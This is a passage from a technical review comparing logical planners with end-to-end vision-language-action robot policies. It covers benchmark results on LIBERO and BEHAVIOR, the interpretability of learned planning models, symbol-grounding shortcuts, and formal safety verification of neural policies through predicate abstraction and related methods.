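Zhu and colleagues trained it on five demonstrations per task from LIBERO, which has four sets of ten tasks. One set varies the layout, one the objects and one the goals. The fourth, LIBERO-Long, has tasks with several steps in sequence. LIBERO-Plus uses the same tasks but changes the camera, the lighting, the wording of the instructions and other conditions.

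| Test | VLA alone | With steps and pointer |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 29.3% | 42.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| Physical arm, 100 trials each | 40% | 60% |

Switching off the pointer during the test lowered success on LIBERO-Long only slightly, from 40.6 to 38.0 per cent. Leaving out the last stage of training, in which the robot practises and learns from its own successes, lowered it to 28.2 per cent. As with the skills in the planner-led systems, dividing a task into steps made that practice possible by putting rewards within the robot's reach. In 640 practice runs, the unmodified VLA never completed a long task, so it had no successes to learn from, while the version with steps succeeded 195 times.

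The unmodified VLA's results on LIBERO-Long also varied more than NS-VLA's, with a standard deviation of 26 points over three training runs, against 10 for NS-VLA. Some of NS-VLA's average advantage may therefore be due to chance.

### Long household tasks without a logical planner

The strongest evidence against the need for a logical planner comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition in simulated houses. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, with 200 recorded human demonstrations of each. A wheeled robot with two arms has to search across rooms, and may have to pour, wipe, spray or slice. People take about six minutes per task on average, and the robot may take up to one and a half times as long. Logical conditions define success in every task, and an entry's Q-score is the fraction of them that it satisfies.

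*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a fine-tuned π0.5 with hand-written correction rules. The winner's full success rate on that year's 50 tasks was 12.4 per cent, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. A year later, He, Ye and colleagues came second with a network that predicts future video and the robot's actions together (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026). *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model with a built-in world model, plus a vision-language model that steps in when something goes wrong.

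| System | Tasks | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, held-out test | 50 | 0.26 | 12.4% |
| He and colleagues, held-out test | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, without corrections, public test | 100 | 0.604 | 40.6% |
| The same system with corrections, public test | 100 | 0.641 | 45.4% |

Success more than tripled in a year, although the time limit became tighter and the number of tasks doubled. None of these systems used a planner to search a domain model. They needed much more computation than the Hanoi experiment, which took 34 minutes of training. He and colleagues used about 7,000 GPU-hours for their base model alone.

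These systems still contain a lot of structure. A kitchen can look the same before and after a step, so the robot needs to know how far the task has got. He and colleagues train a separate network to estimate progress, and it switches on adapters specialised in picking, placing, opening or closing. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found that the equal slices of time they had used as stages in 2025 matched the real steps poorly. They replaced them with 413 stages derived from human annotations of the demonstrations. With these stages and longer training, their single VLA's Q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 50 tasks that both years shared. A network can use stages like these to track where it is in a task, but they have no stated preconditions, so no program can recombine them for a new task.

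Some recent robot systems use a language model in place of a symbolic planner. Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control the robot through code on 14 tasks, and it earned a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their VLA. They chose those tasks because the agent had already done better on them, so the gap overstates its general advantage. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), the language model Kimi K3 directed learned skills on five BEHAVIOR tasks. The system completed 37 of 100 episodes, while π0.5 alone completed 7. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports that agents that write and improve their own control programs averaged a Q-score of 0.465 on six difficult BEHAVIOR tasks.

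These agents are slow and expensive, however. He and colleagues cite a system built on GPT-6 Astra that completed 37 of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks in one attempt each. Including preparation, it used over 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task.

### Where fixed predicates fall short

A short list of facts can also miss details that matter in long household tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that an object between the gripper's fingers may not be securely held. To check, the system tracks whether the object moves with the hand. Even a securely held object may be at an angle that makes the next placement impossible.

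NS-VLA's pointer relies on a simpler test, which is often wrong. Even with the gripper rule, only 68 per cent of the pointer's advances matched a real milestone in the simulator at the time or shortly afterwards, compared with 23 per cent without the rule.

In one experiment in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a real robot making pour-over coffee has to seat a filter on the rim of a cup. If one edge slips below the rim, pushing down again may wedge it, so the robot should lift the filter, realign it and lower it again. At two filter-handling steps, the learned policy succeeded in 14 and 8 of 100 trials when it simply retried after failures, and in 94 and 82 when an added network took the history of the failed attempt into account. A planner that detected the misplaced filter would order the same placement again, much like the plain retries.

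A predicate for a tilted filter and a schema for freeing it would solve this case, but an engineer or a learning program has to find them first. Predicates do seem to be enough for defining when a task is finished. BEHAVIOR scores cooking and cleaning tasks with logical conditions that specify the finished state but not how to reach it.

### Which tasks suit which design

The BEHAVIOR results and the four-block Hanoi result are compatible because they test different kinds of generalisation. Each BEHAVIOR task tested has 200 training demonstrations, so a network can learn the usual order of steps by imitation. The four-block game required an order that no training game contained. A logical planner is the better choice when the right sequence changes with each problem and a few observable facts determine which steps are possible, as in sorting, stacking, delivering to many places or assembling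 parts under strict rules. It is also attractive when demonstrations or computing power are scarce, if someone can supply the predicates and a reliable labelling function.

An end-to-end policy suits tasks that follow much the same steps each time and are difficult mainly because of contact, soft materials or cluttered scenes. It needs many demonstrations of each task, but engineers don't have to anticipate every way a grip can fail. If requests are open-ended and the robot has time to wait, a language model that directs learned skills may be better than either an end-to-end policy or a symbolic planner, since it needs neither hand-written schemas nor a fixed vocabulary. However, it is slower than the planner and doesn't guarantee that each step's preconditions hold in the logical model.

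Unreliable skills limit all three designs, because even a small failure rate per movement compounds over a long task. Better planning therefore helps most once the individual movements work nearly every time, as they did for the winning system in the Hanoi experiment.

None of these studies uses BEHAVIOR to compare a PDDL planner with a language model when each directs the same learned skills. He and colleagues mention a system in which GPT-5.5 directed a combination of π0.5 and task-and-motion planning, a method that searches over logical steps and physical movements together. It completed 43 per cent of episodes on six selected tasks, but that figure alone does not show how much the planner contributed. The most useful test would compare the PDDL planner and the language model on household tasks that nobody had demonstrated and that require familiar skills in a new order.

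## Whether logical models make agents easier to understand and check

A logical model may be worth having even where it doesn't raise the success rate. Supporters argue that it makes an agent transparent, and a warehouse might accept a slower robot in exchange for knowing what the robot will do. Transparency covers four separate questions:

- Can a person read the model of the world?
- Can a person read the policy that chooses the actions?
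- Do the symbols match the world?
- Can an engineer verify the agent's behaviour before using it?

Whether people can understand an agent's model and whether the agent will behave correctly are separate questions. A robot with three short, correct schemas may still misread its camera images, and an engineer may be able to prove that a neural network is safe without being able to interpret it.

### Reading the model

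Anyone who learns the notation can read a single hand-written schema and see, for example, that pick requires an empty gripper. It is harder to see what several schemas allow in combination. The faulty pick schema, which lacks one delete effect, looks plausible line by line and causes errors only when a package has to return to where it started.

Learned models can be harder to read because the learning program picks a vocabulary that suits a planner. IVNTR produced predicates without names, and the solver in the Towers of Hanoi experiment used one predicate for both "x is on y" and "nothing is on x".

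The best evidence that people can check a logical model is the study by Guan and colleagues, in which graduate students who knew PDDL found the errors in GPT-4's schemas. No comparison group looked for errors in another kind of model, so the study does not show that errors are easier to find in schemas.

### Reading the policy

Suppose the delivery robot is at A, holding package p, and has to take it to B. It can move to B, move to C or put the package down at A. Four of the learned forms described earlier handle this choice differently.

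| Form | What it contains for this choice | How a person can predict the step |
|---|---|---|
| BISON rule | If the robot holds x and is at l1, and the goal puts x at l, then move(l1, l) | Match x to p, l1 to A and l to B |
| WL-GOOSE colour count | 4 × (unmet goals) − 2 × (hold facts) − two further colour counts | Colour the graph of each possible next state and add up the weights |
| Python heuristic | A short function | Trace the function for each possible next state |
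| Relational graph network | A list of numbers for every object, updated over 30 rounds | Run the network |

The BISON rule names the action directly. The other three rate the possible next states, and the colour count gives 1 for moving to B, 2 for moving to C and 3 for putting the package down. A language model might write a Python heuristic with the same values:

```python
def h(state, goal):   # goal maps each package to its destination
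    robot = next(f[1] for f in state if f[0] == "rAt")
    total = 0
    for package, destination in goal.items():
        if ("at", package, destination) in state:
            continue                                    # already delivered
        if ("hold", package) in state:
            total += 1 if robot == destination else 2
        else:
            total += 3 if ("at", package, robot) in state else 4
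    return total
```

A programmer can find this function's weakness by reading it. If two packages are at A with the robot and both must go to B, the function returns 3 + 3 = 6, but the shortest plan has 7 steps because the robot has to come back for the second package.

The colour count is also a short formula here, but larger WL-GOOSE models have thousands of weights, and a colour from a later round stands for a pattern of neighbours of neighbours. The graph that Chen and colleagues use for WL-GOOSE leaves out the action schemas, so a weight shows that a pattern goes with a longer or shorter distance, but not why.

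The graph network's estimates might be just as accurate as a logical model's, but no line in the network corresponds to "the robot holds the package". Ståhlberg and colleagues could study what their networks had learned because they chose tasks with known formulas. For clearing a block in Blocksworld, the exact distance to the goal is 2n + H, where n is the number of blocks on top of it and H is 1 if the arm is holding something and 0 otherwise. An engineer who doesn't know the formula in advance has nothing to compare the network's estimates with.

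Readable text does not necessarily help people understand or check an agent. A direct test would be to show people several states, ask them to predict the agent's next action, and measure how quickly they find a planted fault. The experiments on these four forms instead measured results such as problems solved, plan length and running time. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet label the benefits of each system as measured, formal, claimed or not evaluated. By that standard, the interpretability of BISON's rules is claimed. The rules are easier to read than a network's weights, but the researchers did not measure whether people predict or correct the robot better with them.

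### Symbols with the wrong meaning

Readable rules mislead if their symbols don't mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews one cause, called a reasoning shortcut. A system that learns concepts only through the final answers that depend on them can learn wrong concepts that still give the right answers.

The main example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The designers label each training image only with "stop" or "go". The car can therefore classify every training image correctly even if its red-light detector also responds to pedestrians.

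| On the road | Intended reading | Shortcut | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red_light | stop |
| Red light | red_light | red_light | stop |
| Both | pedestrian, red_light | red_light | stop |

This is one of many possible shortcuts. On an empty road, both detectors must be off. In each of the other three situations, the car stops correctly if either detector or both are on, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning the concepts score 100 per cent on the training task. Only one of them is the intended reading, and the training score cannot distinguish it from the others.

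The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose engineers add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. With the shortcut in the table, the car classifies a pedestrian as a red light and drives on. Its explanation for earlier stops was also wrong, since it reported a red light when someone was crossing.

Training on both tasks removes most of the ambiguity. If the car may ignore red lights in emergencies but must still stop for pedestrians, the pedestrian detector has to be correct, and only four of the 27 assignments remain. These four differ in whether red_light is on when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither task. Marconato and colleagues list several remedies, including multi-task training, labelling the concepts directly and editing the rules. They conclude that changing the architecture is not enough, and that researchers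 still lack an effective remedy that needs little labelling.

The theory mainly concerns systems that predict labels, but programs that invent predicates for planners run a similar risk. For example, a program might learn hold(p) from recordings in which every grasp succeeds. A detector for a closed gripper fits these recordings as well as a detector for a held package. If the robot later closes its gripper on nothing, the learned hold(p) becomes true, and the planner continues to the delivery step even though the robot has no package.

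### How a valid plan fails

A labelling function can also have the right meaning and still make mistakes. Suppose packages p and q look alike, and the goal is to take p to B. Package q is at A and p is at C, but the labelling function has swapped them. The planner receives at(p, A) and returns the usual plan to collect p from A. VAL accepts the plan because every precondition holds in the state it received. The robot picks up q and delivers it to B. If the labelling function still mistakes q for p, monitoring detects no error and the goal check passes.

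Monitoring works better when an error has a visible effect. If the labelling function places p at A but the shelf is empty, the grasp fails, hold(p) stays false, and the planner can try again.

Even a small error rate matters when a state has many facts. If a labelling function is right about each of the 121 possible facts in the ten-package delivery problem 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole state right only about 30 per cent of the time.

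*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such errors by comparing two approaches. In one, a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and Fast Downward planned with the answers. The model also checked preconditions before each action and effects after it, and after any mismatch the system read the state again and replanned. In the other, the model chose actions directly from the image. The table gives averages over five open models and several prompting methods.

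| Domain | Model reads facts for a planner | Model chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, rendered images | 46% | 9% |
| Simulated household | 5% | 34% |

The planner had a big advantage in Blocksworld, where the whole scene was visible and the answers were accurate. In the household tasks, errors accumulated even though the simulator supplied facts the camera could not see. The domain model was not the problem, because Merler and colleagues confirmed that a planner with the true state could solve every household task. Better labelling can change the result, as Albinhassan and colleagues showed with a household agent that recorded only confirmed facts.

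The skills that carry out symbolic actions are usually neural networks, which remain hard to interpret even when the actions have readable names. In BISON, a graph network with fewer than 33,000 parameters turns move(A, B) into movements. Chen and colleagues state that the logical policy is a reliable guide only if each of the network's movements either leaves the facts unchanged or changes them in a way that the chosen action allows. A robot that knocks q off a shelf while carrying p violates this condition. Knocking over a vase does not violate the condition if no predicate mentions vases, so an observer who follows only the facts will miss the accident.

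Pacts, the system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), narrows the gap by predicting an action and its logical outcome together. According to the paper, perception errors remain, especially when objects hide one another, and badly chosen predicates make planning brittle.

### What plan validation proves

A validator proves that a plan reaches the goal if the initial facts are true and every action changes exactly the facts in its schema. The proof does not cover the labelling function or the skills, and it covers harm during execution only as far as the model describes it.

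A validator checks one plan from one starting state. A learned policy can produce a different sequence of actions for each starting state and each unexpected event, so an engineer checking the policy has to consider every state it can reach.

### Proving that a neural policy is safe

The easier kind of policy verification looks at single decisions. As *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains, a program checks whether the policy's neural network chooses an unsafe action anywhere in a region of similar states. This check needs no model of what happens next, so engineers can use standard tools for checking neural networks. It is enough to show that a policy never tries to pick up a package when its gripper is full, but it can miss a danger that develops over several steps, such as a car gaining speed until it can no longer stop in time.

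Policy predicate abstraction, which Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues at Saarland University developed, covers whole sequences. In this method a predicate is a condition on the numbers that describe a state, such as x ≤ 7. The method works as follows:

1. Group together all states that satisfy the same predicates.
2. For each pair of groups, ask a constraint solver whether the policy would step from any state in one to any state in the other. If so, draw an arrow between them.
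3. If no path of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe state, the policy is safe, because every real path also appears among the arrows.
4. If there is such a path, check whether the policy can really follow it. If it can, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, add predicates that split the groups more finely and repeat.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 9. It starts between 0 and 3 and must never reach 9, where there is a staircase. Its network moves it right at positions 0 to 5, left at 6 and 7, and right at 8, which is dangerous because that move leads to 9.

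| Round | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–8, 9 | The network steps from 8 to 9, so there is an arrow into the unsafe group. No starting position is one step from 9, so the path is not real. Add the predicate x = 8. |
| 2 | 0–7, 8, 9 | Only position 7 is next to 8, and there the network moves left. No arrow leaves 0–7, so the policy is safe. |

The proof covers all four starting positions, and the bad decision at position 8 does not invalidate it because the robot never gets there. The proof does not show that the robot is useful. This robot walks to position 6 and then moves back and forth between 5 and 6 for ever.

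Step 2 takes a lot of computation with real networks. Each solver query includes the whole network, but only for one decision. Bounded model checking, a common alternative, needs a copy of the network for every step of a path, so its queries grow with the length of the path.

At first, people had to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* and tested 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The problems involved four, six or eight blocks, a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, and a truck that crosses a bridge. With 12 hours per network, the method proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. It took nine seconds on the smallest four-block network and about eight hours on the only eight-block network it proved safe. The general-purpose verifier nuXmv proved none of the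 27 safe.

Researchers have since extended the method. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann) extends it to policies that choose only among applicable actions, which are common in planning but harder to verify. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) calculates bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state when actions can go wrong by chance. For one network that stacks four blocks, the highest such probability over the possible starting states lies between 17 and 19 per cent. The analysis finished within 12 hours for half of the 32 networks tested.

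### Policies designed to be checked

Another way to reduce the computation needed for verification is to give the policy itself a logical form. In a formula neural network, each hidden neuron is an "and" or an "or" over conditions that are true or false, and the last layer adds up weights to give each action a score. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Scherer Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 problems, most of which had more than 100 million states. They then ran policy predicate abstraction on both kinds of policy for up to 24 hours.

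| Policy | Problems where verification finished |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 5 of 26 |
| Formula network trained to copy the chosen action | 12 of 26 |
| Formula network trained to copy the scores of all actions | 16 of 26 |

The largest improvement cut verification time from more than six hours to 43 seconds. The researchers also compared two sets of input conditions. When they took the conditions from the formal model, such as "x ≤ 5" in an action's precondition, the learned formulas were about five times smaller on average and verification finished more often. This is direct evidence that logical structure makes a policy easier to check, but not that it makes the policy easier for people to understand.

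The checks that finished often found a fault. Most of the formula networks were unsafe, and four of those trained to copy scores were proved safe, the same number as for the ordinary networks. The networks that copied scores also reached the goal much less often in some domains. On 18 of the 21 problems where verification of the ordinary network ran out of time, the researchers found unsafe behaviour by running the policy many times. This sampling takes little computation, but it cannot prove that a policy is safe.

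Decision trees offer similar advantages, and *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues) adapts the method to policies that add up the outputs of many trees. Such policies are also easier to repair. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that runs the policy to find unsafe behaviour, then locates the decision after which safety was no longer certain. An optimiser changes the trees' output values as little as possible so that the policy no longer makes that decision. Each state uses only one output from each tree, so the method can identify exactly which values to change. Across 13 domains, repeated repairs made nearly all the policies safer without reducing how often they reached the goal. Attempts to prove the repaired policies safe often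 ran out of time.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that predicate abstraction needs access to the inside of the network and a formal model of the problem. An engineer who verifies a policy this way therefore needs a model of the world, even if the policy was trained without one. The proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as a staircase.

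Each proof also holds only for one problem size and one set of starting states, so a proof for four blocks does not cover five. LeanPlan's proofs about its heuristics, by contrast, cover every size. Extending the network proofs to current robot policies would be a much bigger step, because the 2023 experiments used at most 128 hidden neurons per network, while a VLA such as π0.7 has billions of parameters and takes camera images as input.

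### Recovering symbols from a trained network

For such large networks, researchers have tried to extract symbols after training. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. A probe is a separate classifier trained to read a fact, such as whether an object is on a plate, from the network's activations. On pick-and-place tasks, their probes read object relations and action states with more than 90 per cent accuracy from most layers. They had expected object states to appear in earlier layers than action states, but did not find that pattern. They then connected the probes to DIARC, a symbolic control system, which used them to monitor the robot's state as it worked.

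A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a fact, but not that the policy uses it to choose movements. The probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline, because if an object is on the plate in only a tenth of the images, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90 per cent of the time. Errors also accumulate across facts. The delivery problem with one package has eight possible facts, and eight independent readings at 90 per cent accuracy are all correct only 43 per cent of the time.

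Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, extract the order of a task's phases instead of individual facts. Their system, ENAP, works from human demonstrations or from recorded runs of a trained VLA:

1. A network turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar ones into symbols.
2. Another network summarises what has happened so far in each run.
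3. An algorithm merges histories that lead to similar continuations into one phase. The result is a state machine, a diagram of phases with arrows for the moves between them.
4. During execution, the state machine proposes a rough movement, and a further network adds a correction.

The diagram can show structure that nobody wrote down. In an insertion task, it included an arrow from a failed attempt back to the previous phase so the robot could try again. ENAP beat VLAs by up to 27 per cent when demonstrations were scarce. On the CALVIN benchmark, it also outperformed the VLA it had extracted the structure from, with 39 per cent fewer parameters.

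GPT names each cluster, for example "Hold", based on examples from it. A cluster of images with closed fingers could receive that name even if the gripper is empty in some of them, much like the mistaken hold(p). An engineer could check the diagram automatically, for instance to confirm that a release never comes before a grasp. The result would apply to the robot only if the correction network never overrode the proposed movement in a way that mattered.

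| Route | What it can establish | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validation | One plan reaches the goal from one starting state | True initial facts, correct schemas and reliable skills |
| Policy predicate abstraction | One policy never reaches an unsafe state from any permitted start | A correct formal model, access to the network and a small policy |
| Probing | How accurately a classifier reads chosen facts on test data | Labelled examples that resemble later use |
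| Extracting a state machine | A summary of the recorded behaviour | Recordings that include the important cases |

Validation and predicate abstraction can cover unobserved runs, but both need an explicit model of what actions do. Probing and state-machine extraction don't need one, so engineers can use them on a VLA in an unmodelled kitchen. A probe could stop the arm from pouring when it detects no cup in the gripper, provided that engineers first measure how often it fails to detect an empty gripper.
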